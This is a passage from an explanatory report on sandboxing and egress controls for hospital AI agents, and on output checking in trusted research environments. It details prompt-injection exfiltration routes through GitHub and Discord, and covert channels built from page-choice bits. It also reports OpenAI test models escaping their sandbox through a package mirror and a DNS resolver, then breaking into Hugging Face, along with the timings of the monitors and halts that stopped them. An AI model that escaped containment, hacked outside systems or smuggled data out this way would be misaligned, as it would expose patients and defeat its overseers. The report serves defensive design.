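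Claude Science's default list still includes GitHub, and Anthropic says the agent's code can push changes to it as well as download from it. The permanent blocklist covers anonymous upload sites and other common routes for moving data out, but an outsider with a GitHub account could receive data through GitHub instead. Anthropic applied a narrower rule in the web version of Claude Code, where a separate proxy checks the repository and branch before it adds the real GitHub credential, so the agent can push only where the user has configured.

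### Rules by program and by path

Each rule in NVIDIA's OpenShell pairs a host with the programs that may connect to it, so a rule can let Git reach GitHub but block a Python script. *OpenShell Security Best Practices* explains that OpenShell's proxy gets the program's identity from the operating system's kernel and takes a fingerprint of the program's file on first use. If someone replaces the program during the session, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection.

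For web services, OpenShell can also decrypt each request and check its method and path. The method is the type of request, normally GET for reading and POST for sending data. The path matters for Git because downloading a repository involves a POST request, so a rule that allowed only GET would block downloads. The policy in NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* permits POST on the path Git uses for downloads and leaves out the path for pushing changes.

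Rules can restrict individual values in a web address, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*. A hospital could use such a rule to limit the agent's NCBI searches to the PubMed database, but the rule can't detect whether a search term identifies a patient.

NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (March 2026) claimed that these controls prevent agents from sending data out through network connections. NVIDIA is more cautious in its technical guide, where it warns that data could leak through each permitted endpoint. A month later, Noy Pearl, a researcher at Lasso Security, showed two such routes in *Thinking Outside The Box* (2026). Pearl tested NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw agents inside OpenShell.

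In both tests, the agent installed hostile software while carrying out an ordinary programming request. In the first, the software used GitHub's command-line program to put the agent's stored credentials in a proposed code change on an outsider's repository. The agent recognized the software as hostile only after the credentials had been sent. In the second, the software used Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, to send the sandbox's command history to a Discord server. Both transfers complied with OpenShell's rules, which allowed these programs to contact those hosts.

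A rule that filters connections by program fails here because Node.js runs whatever code it receives, and GitHub's program works with any account whose key it has. Knowing which program opened the connection therefore does little to identify who will receive the data.

Pearl tested an early alpha version and had to make four changes to its configuration. The changes included installing GitHub's program and letting Node.js use Discord, which Pearl says an ordinary user would also have needed. NVIDIA replied that the scenarios fell outside its disclosure programme and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell to limit the impact of such attacks.

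Pearl concludes that fixed allowlists are "fundamentally insufficient" because they can't assess an agent's intent. The tests support a narrower conclusion. The policy allowed the agent to write to GitHub, and a read-only rule would have stopped the proposed code change. If the agent needs to write, a rule can still restrict the account and repository. But when the agent must write to a place that outsiders can read, a fixed rule can't separate a legitimate post from a leak, because both use the same operation. Judging intent would require something like Anthropic's classifier, which has its own miss rate.

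NemoClaw's current baseline leaves out GitHub and messaging services and limits npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, to downloads. That is closer to what a hospital needs, but other defaults can undo these limits. According to NVIDIA, the default tier, "Balanced", adds a broader npm rule. While that rule is active, the proxy checks connections but not individual requests. The "Personal" tier lets every program reach almost any address, including private ones, on the two standard web ports without anyone's approval. A hospital should start from "Restricted" and add only what the task needs.

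OpenShell's method and path rules also start in audit mode, which logs a forbidden request but still forwards it. NVIDIA recommends this mode for finding mistakes in the rules before they interrupt work. The hospital can test the rules this way with synthetic records, then switch to enforcement before the agent reads real charts.

NVIDIA warns in its guide that if the operator puts the model provider's host on the ordinary allowlist, the agent could contact it with a stolen or planted key. This is the weakness that affected Cowork. OpenShell can instead send model requests through its own router, which adds the real key outside the sandbox.

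### Established tools and custom parts

Anthropic also concludes from its incidents that the parts a company builds itself are usually the weakest. The virtual machines, gVisor and system-call filters it used held up, but two parts it built itself, the allowlist proxy and Claude Code's start-up sequence, failed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking for trust, so a stranger's project could start a command without consent. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it processes anything in the folder.

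The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is a few incidents at one company, and the Files API leak only partly supports it. The allowlist proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong, so an established commercial proxy with the same list of domains would have permitted the same upload. The fix is also a custom component, which Anthropic needed because a standard domain filter doesn't check which session a key belongs to.

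A hospital can therefore use an existing virtual machine and basic proxy, but it will have to write its own rules about accounts, operations and patients, and those rules need the most testing. To test the account rule for the model service, staff can create an account outside the hospital's organization and use that account's key to send a request from inside the sandbox. If the request succeeds, the agent could send a patient's chart to an outside account in the same way.

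## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and browsing from stored pages

An allowlist still lets the agent send live requests to the hosts on it, and each request can carry data. An agent can avoid contacting outside sites by reading web pages that another system has already collected. ChatGPT browses this way in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits its connections to the web and other services. OpenAI announced the setting on February 13, 2026 for its managed business and education plans, including ChatGPT for Healthcare. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

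### What Lockdown Mode turns off

The setting targets the last step of a prompt-injection attack, when the data leaves. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, it makes these changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web. Users can still upload and generate them. |
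| Deep research, which runs many searches and writes a report | Off |
| Agent mode, which operates websites for the user | Off |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can use files the user uploads |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't approve network access |

The limit on images would block the method used in Kearns's experiment, where a report carried patient data in an image's address. All the restrictions are fixed rules. Willison values this because no AI system decides which requests to allow, so hostile text can't persuade one to allow them. Willison also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

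Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or whether OpenAI may train on the conversations. It also doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a hospital whose analysts use Codex on patient data has to restrict the agent's network access separately.

Apps are the largest exception. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services where that access conflicts with its protections. On managed plans, administrators decide which apps and actions stay available because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), some critical work depends on them. OpenAI advises against enabling any untrusted app, or any write action whose result an outsider might see. It rates reading from a trusted app, and writing where only trusted people can see the result, as medium risk.

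By that standard, the read-only Epic connection is a medium risk because the agent can use it to read patient data but not to send data anywhere. Posting to a Slack channel with outside members would be a high risk.

OpenAI says leaks remain possible through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed Lockdown Mode and reached a user's entire chat history. OpenAI patched the flaw.

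### Why a stored copy closes a channel

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a defence that ordinary ChatGPT already has against leaking private data in a web address. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that collects public pages, with no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the crawler has already found that exact one. Otherwise it tries another site or warns the user. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because a trusted site can redirect the request to an untrusted one.

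This rule stops the agent from building an address around a patient's name, but the agent still chooses which known page to open. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that the choice itself can carry information. Suppose an attacker watches visits to 1,024 known pages. One choice among 1,024 is worth 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so 100 live fetches reveal:

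100 × 10 bits = 1,000 bits = 125 bytes

At the sizes used earlier for PubMed searches, that is enough for a name, a birth date and ten diagnosis codes.

Embrace The Red suggests keeping each page for a few minutes after the first visit, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either would help a lot if the attacker had only a few dozen pages, since the agent would soon run out of new ones. With 1,024 pages, neither helps much, because a sequence of 100 different pages still carries about 993 bits. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened, but that is still about 468 bits of information, or 58 bytes, which is enough for the name, the birth date and two diagnoses.

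Stored copies reduce the figure to zero. The crawler fetched the pages earlier, for reasons unrelated to the patient, so the site's owner sees the crawler's visits but not which pages the agent chose to read. OpenAI can see those choices, but it receives the conversation anyway.

The protection depends on what happens when a page is missing. OpenAI says browsing in Lockdown Mode sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, so the agent has to do without the page. Fetching missing pages live would reopen the channel. If the system accepted any address, the agent could put the data in the address. If it fetched only known pages whose copies had expired, each fetch could again reveal 10 bits. Queuing missing addresses for the crawler's next round would deliver the same data a few hours later. The crawler therefore has to choose which pages to fetch, and when, without using the agents' requests.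 A hospital that builds its own store for the potassium agent can enforce this, and one that buys the service should ask the vendor how it handles missing and expired pages.

Stored copies also protect data only when ChatGPT itself opens the page. If a clinician clicks a link in the answer, their browser makes a live request. OpenAI gives the example of a useful car-search link that reveals to the site that the user lives in London. A link to a clinic finder could reveal a diagnosis in the same way. ChatGPT asks users to approve some of these links, but the Claude Code tests showed that approval prompts are a weak defence.

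### Hostile text in a stored page

A crawler copies hostile text along with the rest of the page. Suppose someone has edited a page about the patient's blood-pressure drug to remove the warning that it can raise potassium. The agent reads the stored copy and tells the physician to look for another cause of the patient's high potassium. No data leaves, so neither Lockdown Mode nor an egress proxy has anything to block. Omar and colleagues found that models often accept such omissions.

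Storage can also prolong the problem. If the crawler visits before the site's owner repairs the page, the agent keeps reading the bad version until the next visit. But an attacker can't change the stored page halfway through a conversation, and investigators can examine the exact copy the agent read.

The hospital can reduce the risk by limiting clinical answers to publishers it trusts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a search with citations that covers peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and public health sources. A clinician who opens the cited page may notice that the live version has a warning the answer left out.

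### Search terms that identify a patient

The agent has to search for a page before reading it, and a query that combines a rare diagnosis, an age and a small town can identify a patient to the search provider even if no attacker is involved.

Ordinary ChatGPT rewrites the user's prompt into one or more queries and sometimes sends them to outside providers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT may add the user's general location and relevant details from memory. In OpenAI's example, a request for nearby restaurants becomes a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. A patient detail remembered from an earlier conversation could enter a query the same way, and Lockdown Mode leaves memory on.

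On the Enterprise and Edu plans, ChatGPT may send queries to Microsoft's Bing without account details, device identifiers or IP addresses, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. This hides the clinician's identity but not any patient details in the query. ChatGPT for Healthcare doesn't use Bing. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* explains that workspaces eligible for patient data search OpenAI's own index, and it lists their web search as offline only. The query therefore goes to a company that already receives the chart text under contract. These workspaces browse stored pages even without Lockdown Mode, so for a hospital, turning it on mainly removes features such as deep research and agent mode.

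A hospital that builds its own agent and uses an outside search provider doesn't get this protection, and agents readily share details that a task doesn't require. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents requests that mixed necessary details with irrelevant ones. A shopper who needed glucose test strips, for example, might also mention a divorce. They tested two agent toolkits with three OpenAI models that are now old. Each combination of toolkit and model carried out 180 tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites, for a total of 1,080 runs, and every combination disclosed irrelevant details.

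Many of the disclosures came from clicks. On Amazon, GPT-4o with the Browser-Use toolkit openly revealed irrelevant details 905 times by clicking and 182 times by typing. On eBay, it did so 28 times by clicking and 58 times by typing. A clinical agent that filtered a trial registry by age, condition and town would disclose a patient's details through its clicks. A proxy that inspected only search terms could miss this, but browsing from stored pages sends no clicks to the site.

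In a test with 13 shoppers, telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand worked better. With Browser-Use, task success rose in five of six settings, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell by 3.3 points in the sixth. These gains are uncertain because the agent's own model graded its success. Roh and colleagues also report an overall rise from 73.4% to 99.4%, but their breakdown implies a starting point of about 92%.

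Removing details is harder in medicine because the search may need them. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) trained a small local model to rewrite queries so that they kept only what the task required. The medical test used exam questions with irrelevant personal details added. GPT-4o received the rewritten question, and a local model used its reply to answer the original. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, accuracy was 60.7% without outside help and 66.7% with the rewritten queries. GPT-4o scored 79.5% when it received the whole question and answered directly.

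Only 4.2% of the rewritten medical questions leaked an added detail, but that figure doesn't count clues that identify someone in combination. GPT-4o-mini flagged such combinations in 39.6% of the rewrites it checked. The rewriter also invented sensitive details in 6.6% of cases, including one where it added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child's heart. An invented symptom could misdirect a literature search.

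Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, measured how far combined clues narrow the field, using records from 205,504 emergency patients. A local model managed each visit and asked remote models for advice. The remote models could ask for more, including the patient's employer or household. Another model extracted identifying facts from the outgoing messages, and the researchers counted how many of the 205,504 patients matched. These are the results with Gemma 4 12B as the local model:

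| How the local model limits disclosure | Accuracy | Cases that sent a personal detail | Ten or fewer matches, one visit | Ten or fewer matches, all visits linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instructions | 56.4% | 94.3% | 48% | 92% |
| Rewriting each message | 52.6% | 21.2% | 1% | 8% |
| Training on disclosure across the whole visit | 59.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

Messages sent under privacy instructions about one 81-year-old woman with shortness of breath matched just two patients. The trained model described her only as an older adult, which helped leave 22,799 matches. The results of rewriting depended heavily on the local model. Rewriting with the smaller Granite 4.2 8B let a personal detail through in 79.9% of cases.

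The matching test is severe because it assumes that the observer can check the facts against the hospital's full patient list and knows which visits belong to the same person. A search company normally has neither the list nor that knowledge. The training was also specific to the test. When Wang and colleagues trained a version with remote models that never asked personal questions, it sent a personal detail in 80.8% of cases once they did ask.

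The measured leak rate also depends on which model reads the agent's searches. Gurung and colleagues had two models read their privacy-trained agent's searches on the same 100 tasks. StepFun-3.5-Flash recovered private information in 7.3% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14.3%. In the main test, removing every named entity from the agent's searches cut the leak rate from 6.5% to 1.1%, but the share of tasks the agent solved fell from 58.1% to 52.6%.

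### Three tasks without live browsing

In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledges that Lockdown Mode has "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility." OpenAI gives no figures for the loss, and no published test appears to compare clinical answers with the setting on and off. The accuracy figures from Huang, Wang and Gurung measure the effect of sending less, not the effect of reading older pages. For the hospital agent, the loss would vary with the task.

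Relying on stored pages should matter little when the agent checks a drug interaction. Suppose the physician wants to add trimethoprim, an antibiotic that can itself raise potassium, to the patient's blood-pressure drug. Doctors have known about this risk for years, so an old copy of a good reference should include it. The search needs only the two drug names and reveals almost nothing about the patient. A stored page could miss a recent safety warning, so the agent should also check the hospital's own drug database.

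A guideline revised this week is a harder case. If the crawler revisits each page every 30 days, a revision published three days ago has this chance of being in the store:

3 ÷ 30 = 10%

The other 90% of the time, the agent finds the old guideline and may cite it as current. This is more dangerous than finding nothing because the answer looks complete. Showing the date of each stored copy would let the physician judge whether it is recent enough. Lockdown Mode still accepts uploads, so someone who knows about the revision can give ChatGPT the new document. A hospital with its own store of pages can have its crawler check a short list of guideline publishers every night.

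Browsing from stored pages works worst for finding an open trial. Trials open and close, and each site may stop recruiting at a different time, so even a recent copy can lead a patient to a study that is full. Registries also build many result pages only when someone searches, so the crawler is unlikely to have stored the page for a particular combination of condition, age and town. With agent mode off, ChatGPT can't fill in the search form.

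A live search would give fresher results, but it would send the registry details that could identify the patient. The hospital can avoid this by downloading the registry's records each night, if the registry allows it, and matching patients to trials on its own computers. Staff can then call the trial site to ask whether it is still recruiting, without mentioning the patient's name, age or town.

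## OpenAI's rebuilt research network after July 2026

If a hospital keeps its own copies of PubMed and a trial registry, the agent must be able to reach the server that holds them. Like an egress proxy, that server takes requests from the sandbox and may also connect to the outside world, and its software can have flaws. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through flaws in an internal package service that the company had intended as their only outside connection. The models then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

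When Cowork uploaded files to a stranger's account, Anthropic's proxy correctly enforced a rule that was too broad. At OpenAI, the software that formed the boundary failed, so a shorter list of permitted hosts would not have helped. OpenAI published its redesign plan in a technical report on August 26 and described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18.

### Why the package service was a weak boundary

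Before the incident, OpenAI ran each test in its own container. The containers fetched software packages from an internal mirror so they didn't have to contact public registries. A hospital research team might set up a mirror for the same reason, but a mirror is much more complicated than a basic proxy. It stores files, manages accounts and issues keys, and a hostile program can attack any of these functions.

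Many jobs on OpenAI's research machines also used the same credential for the service. Agents on separate tasks exchanged information through the service, although each had its own container. In a hospital, a shared service that agents can write to could carry one patient's data into another patient's session, even if every session starts with a fresh sandbox.

OpenAI first tried to repair the service. On July 5 and 6, it removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed functions and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the next day agents began getting out through a different flaw. Later in July, OpenAI removed the service from that environment.

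Commercial products can have such flaws too. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security company AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let data reach unapproved destinations. At the time of the report, Vercel had no patch, and AIR knew of no attacks using the flaw.

### The new controls

OpenAI rebuilt the network on the assumption that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine. Each control is meant to limit the damage when another fails.

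**Virtual-machine sandboxes** provide a second barrier if code breaks out of its container. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese report on the new training environment, describes a restricted container inside a small virtual machine. Code that escapes the container would need another flaw to escape the virtual machine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the sandboxing requirement to software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. In a hospital, that could include the program that converts the agent's report to PDF.

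Separate network limits apply at the sandbox and at the cluster, the group of machines that runs the sandboxes. The sandbox's limit stops an ordinary script from opening a forbidden connection. If hostile code takes over the sandbox and turns off that limit, the cluster's limit still applies.

OpenAI enforces the cluster's network limits through gateways and independent firewalls. A boundary in a cloud network is largely a group of settings that any account with the right permissions can change, so OpenAI also adds controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries or creating new routes out.

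OpenAI now isolates, restricts or replaces the **supporting services** that high-risk workloads can reach, to address the kind of failure that happened in July. A sandbox with no internet access may still reach a package mirror, a logging system or a private link to another network, and any of these may have a route out.

High-risk workloads get web pages from a stored-page service instead of the live internet, much as ChatGPT uses stored copies in Lockdown Mode. Other workloads can still get permission to fetch live pages, only case by case. OpenAI's earlier web cache let some workloads reach live internet content.

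**Detection of unusual volume** covers leaks through connections that OpenAI has approved. Installing software normally involves short requests and large downloads, so a job that uploads many megabytes stands out. This works for bulk theft but could easily miss a single patient's details, which fit in one PubMed search.

**A fast halt** limits the damage once someone notices a failure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the central system of that name stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself goes down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the November page, explains that the halt happens in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

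### A second failure in September

On September 20, a research model reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS resolver. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after July were insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

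Monitoring worked much better than it had in July. It detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Even so, the agent ran for 2.5 hours, as Stan reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). That leaves more than two hours between the start of the review and the halt:

150 minutes − 18 minutes = 132 minutes

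In August, OpenAI had said that staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. A 35-second switch doesn't help until someone decides to use it. By November, OpenAI had automated that decision for the clearest case, so its system now stops a job when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

In 35 seconds, an agent could send 105 PubMed searches at NCBI's ordinary limit of three per second, and a single search can disclose a patient's name and diagnosis. Even an immediate decision to halt the agent can therefore come too late for one patient. For a hospital, a fast halt mainly prevents a leak about one patient from becoming a leak about thousands.

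### When two controls count as one

OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another. Suppose an attack gets past each of two network filters 1% of the time. If the filters fail independently, the attack gets past both this often:

1% × 1% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose the same administrator password controls both filters. The attack obtains the password 0.5% of the time, which opens both. The rest of the time, each filter has a separate 0.5% chance of failing. Each filter alone still fails about 1% of the time, but the chance of getting past both is much higher:

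0.5% + (99.5% × 0.5% × 0.5%) ≈ 0.5%, or 1 in 200

The shared password makes a leak about 50 times more likely, although each filter looks just as reliable when tested alone. Adding a third filter under the same password would barely reduce that risk. With three independent filters, each with a 1% failure rate, the chance of a leak would be one in a million.

Repeated attempts make the difference larger. If an agent makes 1,000 attempts and each has the same chance of success, at least one gets through about 10% of the time with independent filters and more than 99% of the time with the shared password.

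Controls can share more than a password. Two firewalls may have rules copied from the same faulty template, or a proxy and its alarm may run on the same machine, so anyone who takes over the machine can turn off the alarm. Even controls with no common parts may not fail independently, because an agent that can find an unknown flaw in one filter is more likely to find one in the next. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is therefore optimistic for two filters facing a capable attacker.

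### Whether sandboxing is enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) mostly evaluates other people's arguments on this question. Green describes several missed chances to stop the incident. An OpenAI team saw suspicious activity in late May and did nothing. The company acted in early July only after the agents' traffic had crashed the package service, and then rebuilt the service without fixing a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. Green also points to similar incidents at Anthropic and to the September failure at OpenAI.

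This record suggests that sandboxing is not enough. Well-funded companies with strong security teams failed to contain their agents, and OpenAI failed again after a redesign. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI concedes that even several layers of isolation might not contain a more capable model.

The best reply is that these failures are better evidence about how OpenAI ran its sandboxes than about sandboxing itself. Staff ignored warnings, many jobs shared a credential, and someone misconfigured a resolver. Patching promptly would not have fixed the flaws in the package service, because they were previously unknown. But those flaws gave access to the internet only because the service had a route there, and a sandbox without such a route would have prevented that access.

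That reply is persuasive for a small, simple system, but much less so for a large research network. OpenAI notes that accidental gaps appear when people make mistakes or when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. Its offline training environment still needs connections for metrics, logs and identity checks, and 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's own test agents found weaknesses there too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company uses its strongest models to attack these boundaries. Such tests can find gaps before another agent does, but they can't show that none remain, so a large network needs monitoring as well as a sandbox.

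### What a hospital can copy

A hospital agent needs far fewer connections than a research cluster, so most of OpenAI's controls have a simpler equivalent:

| OpenAI's control | Version for the hospital agent |
|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandbox | One small virtual machine per question, deleted afterwards |
| Separate network limits | Rules on the sandbox's host and on the hospital network, managed through different administrator accounts |
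| Gateways that workloads cannot alter | No permission for the agent or its tools to change network settings |
| Hardened supporting services | Libraries installed in advance, or a read-only mirror with no route to the internet |
| Stored-page service | Local copies of PubMed and selected guidelines |
| Detection of unusual volume | A cap on requests and bytes for each question |
| Fast halt | A switch that cuts the model connection and the sandbox's network |

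The halt should cut both connections because a script that the agent has already started can keep running after the model stops.

The mirror matters most for a clinical agent that installs packages, because that agent depends on a shared service, as OpenAI's did. A separate machine can download and check new packages, then copy them to the mirror. Hostile code that takes over the mirror still has no direct connection to the internet. The hospital should also give each run its own short-lived credential, so that a stolen one soon stops working and staff can tell from the log which run used it.

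The likelihood of an escape in OpenAI's tests doesn't apply to hospital agents. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it ran them without the instructions, filters and action reviews that protect its products. In preliminary experiments, restoring its usual product instructions and surrounding software made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. A hospital agent normally has such safeguards and no reason to look for security flaws, although hostile text could prompt it to look for them.

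The tests also gave agents an unusual incentive to look for a way out. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through the package service. A hospital can create milder pressure of the same kind by asking an agent for an outside scan that the agent has no permission to open. The agent should be able to report that the scan is unavailable and stop, and the hospital should not score that answer as a failure.

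A hospital also can't reproduce the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring when another company runs the model, because that stage inspects the model's internal activity. The hospital can still review tool calls and outgoing requests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a hospital that spends $100,000 a year on model calls would pay about $20,000 more.

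Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code, and OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on training, filters and monitoring. A hospital agent also does real work, but the hospital has less reason to loosen the agent's isolation, because questions like the one about potassium need few connections.

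## Trusted research environments and the checking of outputs

Health researchers have worked under this kind of isolation for years. A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure computing service where approved researchers analyse sensitive data that they may not take away. The NHS in England calls its versions secure data environments. Researchers log in remotely to a system that already holds the data and statistical software and has little or no internet access. The TRE serves as a sandbox, and staff review all results before they leave, much as an egress proxy inspects outgoing traffic.

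TREs are common in Britain. DARE UK, a programme that funds and connects them, surveyed 63 organisations in 2025 and found that together they support nearly 7,000 active projects a year.

### The Five Safes

Most TREs organise their controls under five headings, known as the Five Safes. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), an interview study with 22 TRE operators, describes how they apply them:

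- **Safe people:** only named, approved researchers get in, and they often have to sign an agreement that sets out the penalties for misuse.
- **Safe projects:** the operator approves a particular research question, and the researcher may use the data only for that.
- **Safe data:** staff remove names, replace patient numbers with codes and blur details such as dates of birth.
- **Safe settings:** the computing service limits what researchers can bring in, connect to and copy.
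- **Safe outputs:** staff check each result before it leaves.

No single heading is enough on its own. In *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI in Sensitive Healthcare Data*, Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues show the limits of blurring data by estimating how easily a man in one Swansea postcode district could be identified in an anonymised dataset. If he has never married, someone who knows his sex, marital status, district and full date of birth has a 98% chance of identifying him. Cutting the date of birth to the year lowers that to 6%. If he is in a same-sex partnership, the chance is still 93% with only the year, so the other controls have to protect people like him.

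### One table from request to release

Suppose a research team wants to know how often the blood-pressure drug from the potassium example raises potassium at three clinics. The TRE approves the question and gives the team only the fields it needs. Each patient gets a code that staff use for this project alone, so the team can't match patients across projects. The team's program produces this table:

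| Clinic | Patients on the drug | Patients with high potassium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 24 |
| B | 140 | 13 |
| C | 50 | 3 |
| Total | 400 | 40 |

When the team asks to export the file, a member of staff opens it and checks that no row describes an individual. They then look for small counts, because a neighbour who knows that someone attends clinic C might work out who the three patients are. All 22 operators in the interview study set a minimum count for tables and graphs. Seven set it at five people, two set it at ten, and eight varied it with the project.

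With a minimum of five, the reviewer has to hide clinic C's count. Hiding that number alone doesn't work, because anyone can recover it from the total:

40 − 24 − 13 = 3

The reviewer therefore also hides clinic B's 13, so readers learn only that clinics B and C had 16 cases between them. The reviewer also has to check whether the team's text gives a hidden number in another form. If it gives clinic C's rate as 6%, readers can multiply that by the clinic's 50 patients and get 3.

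For sensitive data, the organisation that owns the records may also have to approve the release. Then the table goes out.

### Two totals that reveal one patient

A table can pass every check and still expose someone when a reader compares it with another table. Suppose the team has released a total of 50 patients with high potassium at a fourth clinic. It later finds that one patient, who is known locally as the clinic's only centenarian, joined the study by mistake. The team excludes her and releases a corrected total of 49. Both totals are far above the minimum, but together they show that she had high potassium:

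50 − 49 = 1

If the total had stayed at 50, readers would have learned that she didn't. Statisticians call this differencing.

Rounding does not always hide the removal of one person from a count. Rounded to the nearest five, 50 and 49 both become 50, but 48 and 47 become 50 and 45. In the second case, a reader who knows that the team removed only one person can tell that she was in the first count. This happens for one total in every five. A stronger rule is to keep every released table and refuse a new one if it differs from an old one by only a few people. The reviewer then has to compare each request with everything the project has already released, and ideally with releases from other projects that use the same patients.

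### Checks built for human pace

Comparing releases is manageable when a team exports a few tables a month, but the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of tables. Because n tables make n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, 10 tables make 45 pairs and 2,000 tables make 1,999,000.

An agent could produce 2,000 tables without bad intent. To check that a result doesn't depend on any single patient, statisticians sometimes repeat an analysis once for each patient, leaving that patient out. On the 400 patients in the example, an agent would get 400 totals, each either 40 or 39. Anyone who could tell which patient each run left out could work out the potassium status of all 400. The agent should export only the conclusion, such as a statement that the result held in every run.

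Some statistical services protect counts by adding a small random error to each one. That also assumes a human pace. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 and the service draws a new one each time, averaging 900 answers to the same question cuts it to:

3 ÷ √900 = 0.1

A program can easily ask the same question 900 times, which few people would do. The service should therefore add the same error to its answer each time it gets the same question, and limit how many similar questions a project may ask.

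Review staff would also struggle to keep up with agents' export requests. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) reports that one investigator's agents logged 18,596 tool results over 96 active days, or about 194 a day. The agents didn't work in a TRE, and many of those results were probably not tables. But if one in ten became an export request and each took 15 minutes to check, one researcher's agents would take up nearly five hours of a reviewer's time every day. Reviewers might also become less careful, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 approval prompts.

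How much output staff must check depends heavily on where the agent's model runs. If the model is inside the TRE, the agent can make thousands of tables there and staff need to check only the few it exports. If the model is outside, every tool result sent to it is a release from the TRE.

Automation of output checking is still at an early stage. In 2022, none of the 22 operators thought software could replace people for export checks, and only two used any software for them. DARE UK reports that SOCRATES, a project on how to scale up output checking, is still running.

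### Patient records inside ordinary files

A table of counts is easy to check because the reviewer can read all of it. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* (Baragilly, Topham and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic patients to recreate three files that staff caught before release at PIONEER, a TRE in Birmingham for acute-care data.

In the first, a researcher wanted to export performance figures for a model. The researcher had saved them in a Python format that stores whole objects from memory, and the file also contained the training data. The second file held a support vector machine, a type of model that keeps some of its training records as part of how it works. The researcher had rescaled those records, but anyone with the averages could reverse that, and the researcher had asked to export the averages too. If a pulse appears as 2.3 and the group has a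 mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the real value is:

80 + 2.3 × 10 = 103

The third file was a web-page report with whole spreadsheets embedded in its code, including some counts of one. A reviewer who opened the report in a browser might not have seen them.

File size was a poor guide because the support vector machine was small. The software gave no warning. Baragilly and colleagues recommend refusing such binary files where possible and exporting plain-text tables with small counts removed. The team can then format the report outside the environment, which an agent can do from a plain table in seconds. The paper doesn't estimate how often such files occur.

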